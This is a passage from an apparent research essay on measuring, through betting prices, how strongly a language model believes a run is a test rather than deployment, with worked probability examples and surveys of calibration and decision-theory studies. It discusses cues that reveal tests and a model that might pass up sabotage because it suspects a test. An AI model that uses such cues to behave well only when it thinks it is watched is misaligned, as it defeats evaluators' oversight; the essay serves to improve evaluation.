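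In the example with 100 runs, this verdict would change the odds of a test from 1:9 to 18:9, a credence of 0.67. Nearly all of the 10 tests would look like tests, but so would about 5 of the 90 deployed runs. If only one run in 1,000 were a test, the same verdict would leave the credence below 0.02. A model can therefore notice that a conversation looks very much like a test and still reasonably believe it is probably real.

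These figures are only a guide to what a model could infer during a run. The classifier read the whole conversation, while a model that receives a bet early has seen less of it. The classifier relied heavily on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people informally testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

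Halfers and thirders still disagree after seeing the same cue. When release is uncertain, the thirder starts with odds of 2:9 that it is being tested, and the halfer with 11:9. After a cue that is 18 times as likely in a test, their credences are 0.80 and 0.96. The halfer's odds are still 5.5 times the thirder's, but the difference matters less as both credences approach 1.

The absence of a cue can also be informative. Kovařík and colleagues consider runs that contain either a conclusive cue about whether they are tests or no cue at all. Suppose that half of the 10 tests contain a cue and none of the 90 deployed runs do. A model that finds no cue is then in one of 5 tests or 90 deployed runs, so its credence that it is being tested falls to 0.05. If instead half of the deployed runs and none of the tests contained a cue, its credence would rise to 10/55, or 0.18.

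The evidence here is that *this* run contains the cue, which is a stronger fact than that some run does. Barlow finds that the physicists Hartle and Srednicki confuse the two in a paper. Suppose a universe goes through 1,000 cycles, nearly all with observers, and two theories of it are equally likely at first. Every cycle is red under the first theory, and only one is under the second. Someone almost certainly sees red under both theories, so that fact barely favours either. But an observer who sees red in her own cycle should give the second theory a probability of only 1/1,001, and halfers and thirders agree on this. Similarly, a rare cue will almost certainly turn up somewhere in a large deployment, so its presence in a model's own run is much more informative than its presence in some run.

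Some suspicious features are useless as cues because they are equally common in tests and deployment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates features of the task from features of the environment in which the model works. A task that makes a model suspect a test will raise that suspicion equally often in deployment if it is just as common there, but an artificial environment that appears only in tests is a real cue. The UK AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding tool, to see how the model reacts to real tasks in real environments.

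The offer of a bet can also be a cue. Suppose an evaluator offers tickets in all 10 tests but in only one of the 90 deployed runs. The model's credence that it is in a test should be 0.10 before the offer and 10/11, or about 0.91, after it. A model that bets according to its credence will then pay 0.91 for the ticket. That price reflects what the model believes after seeing the offer, but it would mislead an evaluator who wanted to know what the model believes in ordinary runs. To avoid this, the evaluator has to offer the ticket at the same rate in tests and in deployment.

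### When a test reuses a real conversation

Williams and colleagues collected their figures while studying a new kind of test they call *deployment simulation*. They take a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The model they want to test then writes the next reply. They compare how often it misbehaves in these replies with how often it does so after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

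Such tests contain few cues. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, and 5.38% of the real ones. If all 10 tests in the earlier example were like this, the verdict "this looks like a test" would leave a model's credence that it is being tested at about 0.10.

Replaying real conversations makes it less clear what "test" means. The user and the request were real, but the user will never see the new reply. By the definition used so far, the run is a test, because its purpose is to measure the model. A model might reasonably read the word differently and refuse the ticket because the conversation in front of it really took place.

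The distinction between a test and real use is even less clear in coding work. OpenAI also simulated about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent. The tested model could not safely run commands on live systems, so a second language model predicted their results, using the original session, the code and records of similar commands. When a judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. A session like this starts as real work and ends as a simulation, so the question "Is this conversation a test?" has no single answer.

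Deployed runs can also resemble tests. OpenAI uses the same automated graders on real conversations after release, and some users chat with a model only to see what it can do. The table shows how much the wording of a ticket could matter in an invented set of 1,000 runs that a model cannot tell apart.

| Kind of run | Number of runs | "A tester invented this situation" | "No user will receive this reply" | "Someone will use this reply to judge the model" |
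|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenario | 10 | true | true | true |
| New reply to a past conversation | 90 | false | true | true |
| Deployed run that the developer later grades | 45 | false | false | true |
| Deployed run in which a user tries out the model | 45 | false | false | true |
| Any other deployed run | 810 | false | false | false |
| Fair price of the ticket | | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

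The prices range from 0.01 to 0.19, although the model's beliefs about its situation are the same throughout. An evaluator who offered a ticket on "this run is a test" and got a price of 0.19 would not know whether the model thought tests were common or defined "test" broadly.

The right answer also depends on the evaluator's methods. If the evaluator asked for 20 new replies to each of the 90 past conversations instead of one, there would be 1,800 such runs, and the fair price of the ticket on "no user will receive this reply" would rise from 0.10 to 1,810/2,710, or 0.67. A model that knew about the change should raise its price, even though no single run would look different.

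De Finetti's rule that someone must be able to settle a bet therefore requires more than a true-or-false label on each run. The offer needs a *settlement condition*, which states exactly what makes the ticket pay and who decides. For example, the ticket could pay 1 if the developer's records show that no user received the reply in which the model accepts or refuses it, and 0 otherwise. Later grading of the reply would not affect the payout. This wording covers simulated deployments and coding sessions that are only partly real, because it concerns a single reply and not the whole conversation. An outside evaluator would need the developer's records to settle the bet.

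## Whether winnings in a test are worth anything to the model

A settlement condition makes clear when a ticket pays, but the payment may be worth nothing to the model. Testers often invent the people, files and money in a test, so a model may reason that if this run is a test, its winnings are invented too. A ticket on "this run is a test" would then pay only when the payment is worthless, as with the ticket on heads in Forgery.

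A bet on whether the model is being tested may violate the condition that Bradley and Leitgeb drew from Forgery, even if nobody swaps the banknotes. Someone interpreting the price in Forgery knows exactly when the money is worthless, but an evaluator does not know how much a model values what it wins in a test.

### The value ratio

The *value ratio* is what a unit of winnings is worth to the model in a test, divided by what it is worth in deployment. It is 1 if the model values winnings equally in both, and 0 if winnings in a test are worth nothing to it.

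Suppose a model considers only the bet in front of it. Its credence that it is in a test is *c*, and its value ratio is *v*. A ticket costs *q* and pays 1 if the run is a test. With probability *c*, the model gains 1 − *q* units worth *v* each. With probability 1 − *c*, it loses *q* units worth 1 each. Its betting price is the *q* at which these balance:

*c* × *v* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *c*) × *q*.

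Rearranging gives

price/(1 − price) = credence/(1 − credence) × value ratio.

The model therefore bets at odds equal to its credence odds multiplied by the value ratio. In the example of uncertain release, a thirder has a credence of 2/11, or odds of 2:9. If its value ratio is 1/2, it bets at 1:9 and pays 0.10. So does a model with a credence of 0.10 and a value ratio of 1.

| Credence in a test | Price if ratio is 0 | Price if ratio is 1/2 | Price if ratio is 1 | Price if ratio is 2 |
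|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 2/11 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

A ratio above 1 is possible too, for instance if a model cares about its test scores and thinks its winnings count towards them.

If winnings in a test are worth nothing to the model, the value ratio is 0, and so is the price of a ticket on "this run is a test" at any credence below 1. A model that was 95% sure it was in a test would pay nothing for that ticket and up to 1 for a ticket on "this run is deployment". An evaluator who read those prices as credences would conclude that the model did not suspect a test. The two prices add up to 1 whatever the value ratio is, so the usual check for a Dutch book would not reveal the mistake.

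The decision rule can distort the price further. In the example of uncertain release, the evidential halfer has a credence of 0.55 but pays 0.18. With a value ratio of 1/2, it would pay 0.10. A price of 0.10 could therefore come from a credence of 0.10, 0.18 or 0.55.

### State-dependent utility

Economists say an agent has *state-dependent utility* if the value of the same money to her depends on how the world turns out. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and who thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

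She turns down a higher premium because she would value money far more if her husband were well enough to enjoy it with her. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will wrongly infer that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. Her price is consistent with her beliefs if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers. She gives paralysis odds of 9:1, and 9 × 1/81 = 1/9, which corresponds to a price of 0.10 per dollar of cover.

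More bets of the same kind would not help the observer separate credence from value. The two affect a bettor's choices only through their product, so if one rises and the other falls in proportion, every choice stays the same. For example, a model with a credence of 2/11 that it is being tested, which values winnings in a test half as much as winnings outside one, makes the same choices as a model with a credence of 1/10 that values both equally. This holds for all bets whose payoffs depend only on whether the run is a test.

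Tsakas uses this to show that no payment scheme based on such bets can guarantee an honest report. If two agents have different credences but identical preferences among bets, they prefer the same report, because each report amounts to choosing a bet. That report is false for at least one of them. Karni and Safra had already stated a similar conclusion in the title of *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996).

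The standard theories avoid the problem by assuming that a prize has the same value however the world turns out. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this assumption a tacit convention. The axioms of rational choice do not imply it, so a probability inferred from a person's choices may not match what they believe.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made a related point in 1990 with dollars and yen. Suppose, with invented exchange rates, that a dollar will buy 100 yen if it rains and 200 if it stays dry. Someone who thinks rain has probability 1/2, and values dollars equally either way, will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A yen is worth twice as much to her if it rains, so she will pay about 67 yen for a ticket that pays 100 yen if it rains. An observer who sees only the yen bets and assumes that a yen has constant value will infer a credence of 2/3.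 Both sets of bets are consistent, and an observer can't tell from either which currency has constant value.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives probabilities from choices, told Robert Aumann in a letter that the difficulty was serious but that "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists see no need for anything better, since a wrong split between credence and value still predicts every bet correctly. Tsakas replies that people often want to know a belief for another purpose. The husband's employer might want to renew his contract only if he is likely to recover, and the 90% figure would badly mislead the employer. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model passed up sabotage because it thought it was in a test needs the model's actual credence.

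### When the agent has something else at stake

An ordinary financial interest can also produce a value ratio other than 1. Suppose someone has savings of 100, values every doubling of her wealth equally, and will receive a bonus of 100 if an event happens. The bonus would double her money, so one more dollar would be worth half as much to her. In a small bet on the event, her value ratio is therefore 1/2, and with a credence of 1/2 she will pay only 1/3 for a ticket.

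*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) compares three ways of finding an expert's probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. If the expert values every extra dollar equally, all three give her true probability. If she doesn't, but has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, while scoring rules and promissory notes work only in the limit, as the payments shrink towards zero. If she doesn't value every extra dollar equally and also has another stake in the event, all three can fail.

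The reassuring result for an expert who values every dollar equally does not extend to a model that thinks test winnings are fictional. A bonus does not change how much that expert values another dollar, but the model considers dollars won in a test worthless.

People respond to stakes roughly as the theory predicts. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) asked people how likely various results were when rolling two ten-sided dice, and rewarded their answers using a version of the Brier score. Those who would also get a bonus if the event occurred reported significantly lower probabilities. Because the probabilities of dice rolls are known, the researchers could tell that the reports were biased. When the rewards were purely hypothetical, the reports were less biased but noisier.

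### Lottery tickets, coin tosses and very large prizes

Paying in chances of a single prize solves the problem of an agent who values each extra dollar less than the last. It does not remove the value ratio. In the scheme with a randomly drawn probability *x*, the model chooses between a ticket that wins the prize if the run is a test and a lottery that wins it with probability *x*. If the prize is worth *v* in a test and 1 in deployment, the ticket is worth *cv* and the lottery is worth *x*(*cv* + 1 − *c*). The model is indifferent when

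*x* = *cv*/(*cv* + 1 − *c*),

which is the same as its betting price. With a credence of 2/11 and a ratio of 1/2, it reports 0.10. The Brier score leads it to report 0.10 too, since the ratio multiplies the penalty in a test and leaves the penalty in deployment unchanged.

An evaluator might hope to discover the ratio by adding a bet on something with a known probability, such as a fair coin. Suppose a ticket costs *q* and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. In a test, the model expects to gain ½ − *q* units worth *v* each. In deployment, it expects to gain ½ − *q* units worth 1 each. The overall value is

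(*cv* + 1 − *c*) × (½ − *q*),

so the model pays 1/2 whatever its credence and value ratio are, unless it is certain of being in a test where winnings are worthless. The ratio cancels because the coin is just as likely to land heads in a test as in deployment. A sensible price for the coin shows that the model can price a simple bet, but says nothing about whether it thinks test winnings are real.

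Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, and Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment Is Unobservable*, proposed using very large prizes. Their methods assume that an agent can value money only up to some limit, and their estimates get closer to the agent's true belief as the prizes grow. Tsakas points out that the experimenter must then either spend an enormous amount or rely on imaginary prizes. For a language model, the promise of a fortune could also be a strong cue that the run is a test.

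Jaffray and Karni also describe a method that first uses the agent's choices to work out what hidden payments she would receive in each case, then adjusts for them when measuring her belief. This would help with the person who expects a bonus, but not with the wife, whose preference has nothing to do with hidden payments.

### Measuring belief and value separately

An evaluator can measure the value ratio by tossing a fair coin to choose between one test and one deployed run, and telling the model so. Halfers and thirders then both put the odds of a test at 1:1, so the model's credence is known, and the odds at which it bets equal the value ratio whatever its decision rule. A model that pays 1/3 is betting at odds of 1:2, so its ratio is 1/2.

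The evaluator can then correct the model's price in ordinary runs. If the model pays 0.10, dividing its odds of 1:9 by the value ratio of 1/2 gives 2:9, or a credence of 2/11 if it is a causal agent. Karni and two colleagues suggested a similar method for people in 1983, using imaginary choices with given probabilities. An evaluator can toss a real coin, but the correction works only if the model believes the description and has the same value ratio in ordinary runs. The ratio might differ if, for example, an unusually formal announcement persuades the model that the winnings are real only in this run.

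Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes asking about a second fact connected to the first. Suppose the paralysed husband has entered a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which he got. A bet on whether he got the drug that counts only if he recovers therefore avoids the problem, because a dollar has the same value to her whether she wins or loses. The same is true of a bet that counts only if he stays paralysed.

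Suppose these bets show that her probability that he gets the drug is 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he does not. If her overall probability that he recovers is *y*, then 0.80*y* + 0.40(1 − *y*) must equal 0.50, so *y* is 0.25. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.50 chance of a placebo gives a 0.10 probability that he recovers if he gets the placebo, which matches what she believed about his recovery before anyone mentioned the trial.

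The same method could work for a model. Suppose a test means any run whose reply no user will receive. The evaluator tosses a fair coin in every run. If it lands heads, the developer withholds the reply and sends the user a different one, which makes the run a test. If it lands tails, the run continues as it would have done anyway. The model knows this but does not see the coin. If its credence in a test was *c* before it heard about the coin, then

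P(heads, given a test) = ½ ÷ (½ + ½*c*) = 1/(1 + *c*).

The evaluator now sells the model a ticket on heads, and refunds the price if the run turns out not to be a test. The value ratio cancels because the model can gain or lose only in a test. A causal agent with a credence of 0.10 pays 10/11, or 0.91, and one with a credence of 2/11 pays 11/13, or 0.85. The original bet could not distinguish these two agents if the first had a value ratio of 1 and the second a ratio of 1/2.

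The method assumes that the reason a run is a test doesn't affect how much the model values its winnings. This may not hold, since the model could value winnings more in a real conversation whose reply the developer withholds than in an invented scenario. Tsakas accepts that choices among bets can never fully confirm such an assumption, but argues that it can be much easier to defend than the one it replaces. The method also doesn't identify the model's decision rule. In the example of uncertain release, the evidential halfer pays 11/13 too, despite having a credence of 0.55. Both this method and the correction with a known credence fail if winnings in a test are worth nothing to the model, because a bet that pays only in a test then gives the model no reason to answer carefully.

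### Keeping the bet from changing the task

A bet can also change the behaviour the evaluator wanted to study. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) consider people who are rewarded for a decision and then rewarded again for reporting a related belief. For example, someone answers a multiple-choice question and then states how likely the answer is to be correct. If the second reward is higher for more confident reports that prove right, a person who is unsure may do best to pick an obviously wrong answer and then report confidently that it is wrong.

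A researcher can always reward an honest report without changing which decisions are best if the question is about the payoff the person expects from their decision, or about how much they would pay to replace it with the best one. For other questions, this is often impossible. For example, in a test with several questions and a reward for each correct answer, a researcher cannot do this for the probability that the person's score exceeds some cutoff, but can do it for the expected improvement from one part of the test to another.

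These limits apply only if the answer depends on the person's decision. Whether a run is a test normally does not depend on what the model does in it, so a researcher can use the standard method of choosing at random whether to reward the decision or the report. An evaluator cannot copy this method exactly, because a model may care about its task for reasons other than a reward the evaluator controls. Small winnings would give the model less reason to let the bet affect how it does the task.

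The wording of the ticket can reintroduce the problem. Suppose it pays if "someone will use this reply to judge the model", and the developer reviews any reply that looks suspicious. The model could then win by behaving suspiciously. An evaluator who saw more misconduct in runs with a ticket might blame the model's values when the ticket was the cause. A ticket on "no user will receive this reply" has the same flaw if the developer blocks replies that break the developer's rules, so the settlement condition should exclude replies blocked for that reason.

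### Paying real winnings in tests

The most direct remedy is to make the winnings real in tests as well as in deployment. For example, a developer could keep an account for the model across all its runs and give the balance to a charity. Like Armstrong's Beauty with her cause, a model that wanted to raise money for the charity would have no reason to care which run the money came from. If it also believed that the developer would donate the money, its value ratio would be 1.

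The model does not have to believe the promise completely. Suppose it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the developer will honour the account, in tests and deployment alike. Its doubts then reduce the value of gains and losses equally in both, and the ratio is still 1. If it thinks the developer will honour 90% of balances from deployment but only 45% of those from tests, the ratio is 1/2. Reassuring the model only about deployed runs would make the price less accurate.

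In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus compensation for openly objecting to a training goal it disagreed with, instead of pretending to go along with it, and they followed through. This shows that a developer can honour a promise made in an experiment. The experiment tested whether Claude would accept a deal. It didn't compare how Claude valued the same payment in a test and in deployment, so it doesn't reveal a value ratio.

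A model cannot check a bank account during an ordinary run, so it has to judge a promise of payment by what it has learned about the developer. False offers of payment in invented scenarios give it a reason to doubt real ones. A developer that wants to use bets in tests therefore has to avoid similar false offers in its other tests, or give the model a way to tell real offers from false ones that works equally well in tests and in deployment.

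## How language models bet and choose

Correcting a model's price for its decision rule and value ratio makes sense only if the price depends on the model's beliefs. Researchers can check this by having the model bet on questions with known answers. If its bets follow its beliefs, it should stake more on the answers it is more likely to get right.

### Large and small stakes

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had language models bet a fictional currency called LLMCoin. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted which answers would be correct. In the control runs they only made predictions. In the betting runs they started with 1,000,000 coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, at even odds. Each of the three went through all the questions three times with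 bets and three times without, so together they made 5,400 predictions under each condition.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The models were more accurate when they staked more, so their bets carried information about their confidence. But the size of a stake is a poor guide to how likely the model thought it was to win. Staking a few hundred coins out of a million at even odds suggests that the bettor sees hardly any advantage in the bet, yet the models won about three-quarters of those bets.

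The models also did not bet to maximise expected value. Each round had 150 predictions, and the stakes in a round could not add up to more than the model's current balance. With a million coins, doing so would have meant putting 100,000 on each of the ten or so predictions the model was most confident in and a single coin on each of the others. In 36 rounds, the models staked 40,000 or more only 170 times. Todasco compares Qwen to a bettor who sizes each stake according to its advantage, much as Abramowitz's Beauty does to grow her wealth.

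Betting had little effect on accuracy. The models were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant with nine runs in each condition (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last in the betting runs and by 2.9 in the control runs, but the betting runs had started about 4 points lower. Because the control runs recorded no confidence ratings, the experiment can't show whether betting reveals more than asking for a probability.

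### Confidence that is too high

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 three-round debates among ten models. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning. The researchers told the models to think of the bet as a dollar amount, but it served as a rating of the model's chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's arguments, and rose to 83.3 by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75.

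Models that debated copies of themselves raised their average bet on winning from 64.1 to 75.2. A bookmaker who sold each copy a ticket paying 1 for a win, priced at that final average, would collect about 1.50 and pay out 1.

In another version, the researchers told each model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average bet started at 50.0 but still rose to 57.1. The models' starting bets also varied widely, with Gemini 2.0 Flash betting only 36 on average. This matters for the proposal to measure a model's value ratio by telling it that a fair coin chose between a test and a deployed run. A model may not accept the stated probability, or may drift away from it over a long task, so the evaluator should offer the bet soon after telling the model about the coin.

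Models can be overconfident outside debates too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answers an 88% chance of being correct, but 79% of those answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones.

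In one set of questions, the models had to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the true age. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from official life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Over the whole set, the five models marketed as reasoning models, such as GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were well calibrated, with an average confidence of 53.5% and a success rate of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a success rate of 52.8%.

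The chat models also gave round numbers 91% of the time, and the reasoning models 61%. Rounding could easily hide the difference between credences of 0.10 and 2/11.

Researchers can also write cases whose probabilities they know exactly. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses short reports generated from simulated worlds, including one about a company with a 0.123 probability of defaulting on its debts. Of the 16 models tested, either GPT-5.6 Terra or Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities in each of the three worlds. Before asking a model whether it is being tested, an evaluator could offer it bets on cases like these to see how its prices differ from the known probabilities.

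### Whether the same belief drives different choices

An overconfident model may still act on what it believes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a causal link between a model's confidence and its choice to decline a question, which resembles turning down a bet. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with the option of not answering. Their confidence the first time predicted when they would decline, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the other factors the researchers considered.

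The researchers then changed the confidence of one model, Gemma, directly. They compared its internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it wasn't, then added or subtracted the difference while it worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined to answer less often when they boosted its confidence and more often when they suppressed it. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities it gave the possible answers.

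*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that models differ in how confident they must be before they act, so two equally confident models can make different choices. Kumaran and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of their analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

The odds of a bet determine how confident a model should be before accepting it. For example, a bet that wins 2 or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/3. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) compared such bets with two equivalent instructions. One was to act if the probability was above 1/3, and the other was to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the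 results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision.

The researchers then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's belief, could explain all the answers. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and a belief inferred from the decisions predicted the stated probabilities. These predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted their statistical model to two of the three kinds of instruction and applied it to the third. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

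Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of inferred beliefs, especially in capable models, so for ordinary facts an evaluator may learn about as much by asking for a probability as by offering a bet. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change considerably as it reasons. A bet at the end of a run may therefore not reveal what the model believed earlier, when it passed up a chance to sabotage the software.

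*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a method closer to finding a betting price. A model made a series of decisions about the same case, each with a different probability threshold. The threshold at which it switched from acting to not acting revealed its belief. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched only once in at least 95% of these series, as a consistent agent should. Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 switched closer to the stated probability than Llama 4 or a version of Qwen 3.6 without extended reasoning did.

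Switching points were less informative in some earlier models. *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* describes an informal test in which several of these models chose between two bets, one of them about prime numbers, without reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never switched until the implied probability was about 1 in 10,000, far below the correct value. The switching points of GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 were too high.

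### Endorsing a decision theory and acting on it

To infer a credence from a price, an evaluator also needs to know the model's decision rule. Much of the evidence about that rule comes from *Newcomb's problem*, in which a very reliable predictor lets someone take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected them to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can no longer change what is inside.

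In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about this and similar problems, now known as DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers, and another 130 ask about a model's own attitudes. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the first group, where random guessing would score 40%. Current models therefore understand these problems very well, but a model can know what each theory recommends without following either.

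The attitude questions are meant to show which decision theory a model favours, but some are hard to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one that asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will make an AI agent behave more like a causal decision theorist. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But a model that preferred evidential decision theory could also answer "No" if it thought the matter too minor for a warning.

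When asked directly which decision theory they prefer, many current models name a third one, *functional decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. It agrees with evidential decision theory about Newcomb's problem and about cooperating with an exact copy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers.

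The same post describes an experiment that changed both what a model did and what it endorsed. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas in which it could give up one point to give two points to a copy of itself. They scored each response against other responses to the same prompt. If a share *p* of the others cooperated, cooperating earned 2*p* − 1 points on average and refusing earned 2*p*. Training therefore reinforced refusing, which always scored one point more, even though each response would earn 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all refused.

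After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from evidential to causal, and two changed the other way. Training a model to make one kind of choice can therefore change its stated views, and an evaluator should not assume that a new model has the same decision rule as its predecessor.

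Those views also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never said in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it said so 18 times. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where most users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi answered "no" every time, before and after training.

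A model may also be wrong about its own choices. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model gave for its possible choices differed from those implied by the choices it made. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that a model may not act on the reasons it gives. Models may just repeat arguments from their training data. One comment on that post notes that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but rare among philosophers.

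The facts in a scenario can affect the choice too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity can lead models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. A model might therefore treat its bet as evidence about its other runs only if it thinks those runs are similar enough to the current one.

### How models answer Sleeping Beauty

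*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test of seven models current in early 2026. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). When asked for their personal answers, all seven gave the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty and took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

The test used very few prompts, and the models' confidence changed with small changes in wording. Claude sometimes took the double-halfer view, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts that argued for it and discussing them at length. The striking agreement among the seven models may partly reflect what they had read.

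The test also shows how hard it is to identify a decision rule from a choice. The author asked what the models would do if the closed box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time, so someone who took only the closed box would expect

0.99 × 1,001 = $990.99,

and someone who took both would expect

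0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = $1,010.01.

Grok made much the same calculation but still took one box, a choice the author describes as more principled. But an evidential decision theorist would use the same figures and take both boxes unless the predictor was right more than 99.95% of the time, so DeepSeek's switch is consistent with evidential decision theory. To infer a model's decision rule from its choice here, an evaluator would have to know how reliable the model thinks the predictor is.

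The two answers that all seven models gave together make their bets hard to interpret. If a model had a credence of 1/3 in heads and counted its purchases at both wakings, it would bet like the evidential thirder, whom a bookmaker can force into a certain loss.

However, the models may not have meant 1/3 as a credence. The author suggests that they may find it easier to choose the most profitable bet than to decide what is true. A model that calculated the best price to pay at every waking would also arrive at 1/3, as Armstrong's method does, without any belief about which waking it was in. Offering bets under both payout rules could help distinguish the two explanations. The evidential thirder would pay 1/5 when every ticket counts and 1/3 when one random ticket counts, while a model following the best policy would pay 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. No published experiment appears to have offered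 models these bets.

### Bets about being tested

As of early December 2026, there also appears to be no published study in which language models bet on whether they are being tested. The closest studies ask them directly. For example, in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were being evaluated, even when their instructions described the run as deployment.

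In a conversation published as *an anthropic model attempts to reason anthropically*, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 for its credence that the conversation was an evaluation, and it said 0.35. The user then asked it to count runs as a thirder would. Claude estimated that prompts like this one were about a thousand times as common in evaluations as in ordinary use, which gave a credence of 0.999. But the conversation contained a real-looking email address and notes from months of earlier work, which an evaluator would rarely invent. After allowing for that, Claude settled on 0.45.

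Claude was right to reject 0.999, because a thirder should count only runs that match all its evidence. The change from 0.35 to 0.45 is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect pressure from the user, who had urged Claude to commit to a number and to admit if its first answer was too low or too high. A bet would have given Claude a stated reason to be accurate, but the price would still have depended on which runs it counted.

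In experiments on ordinary questions, capable models seem to use the same beliefs when they bet as when they state probabilities. This gives some reason to expect that a capable model could handle a bet on whether it is being tested, because part of its uncertainty about that concerns ordinary facts, such as how often real users write a certain kind of request.

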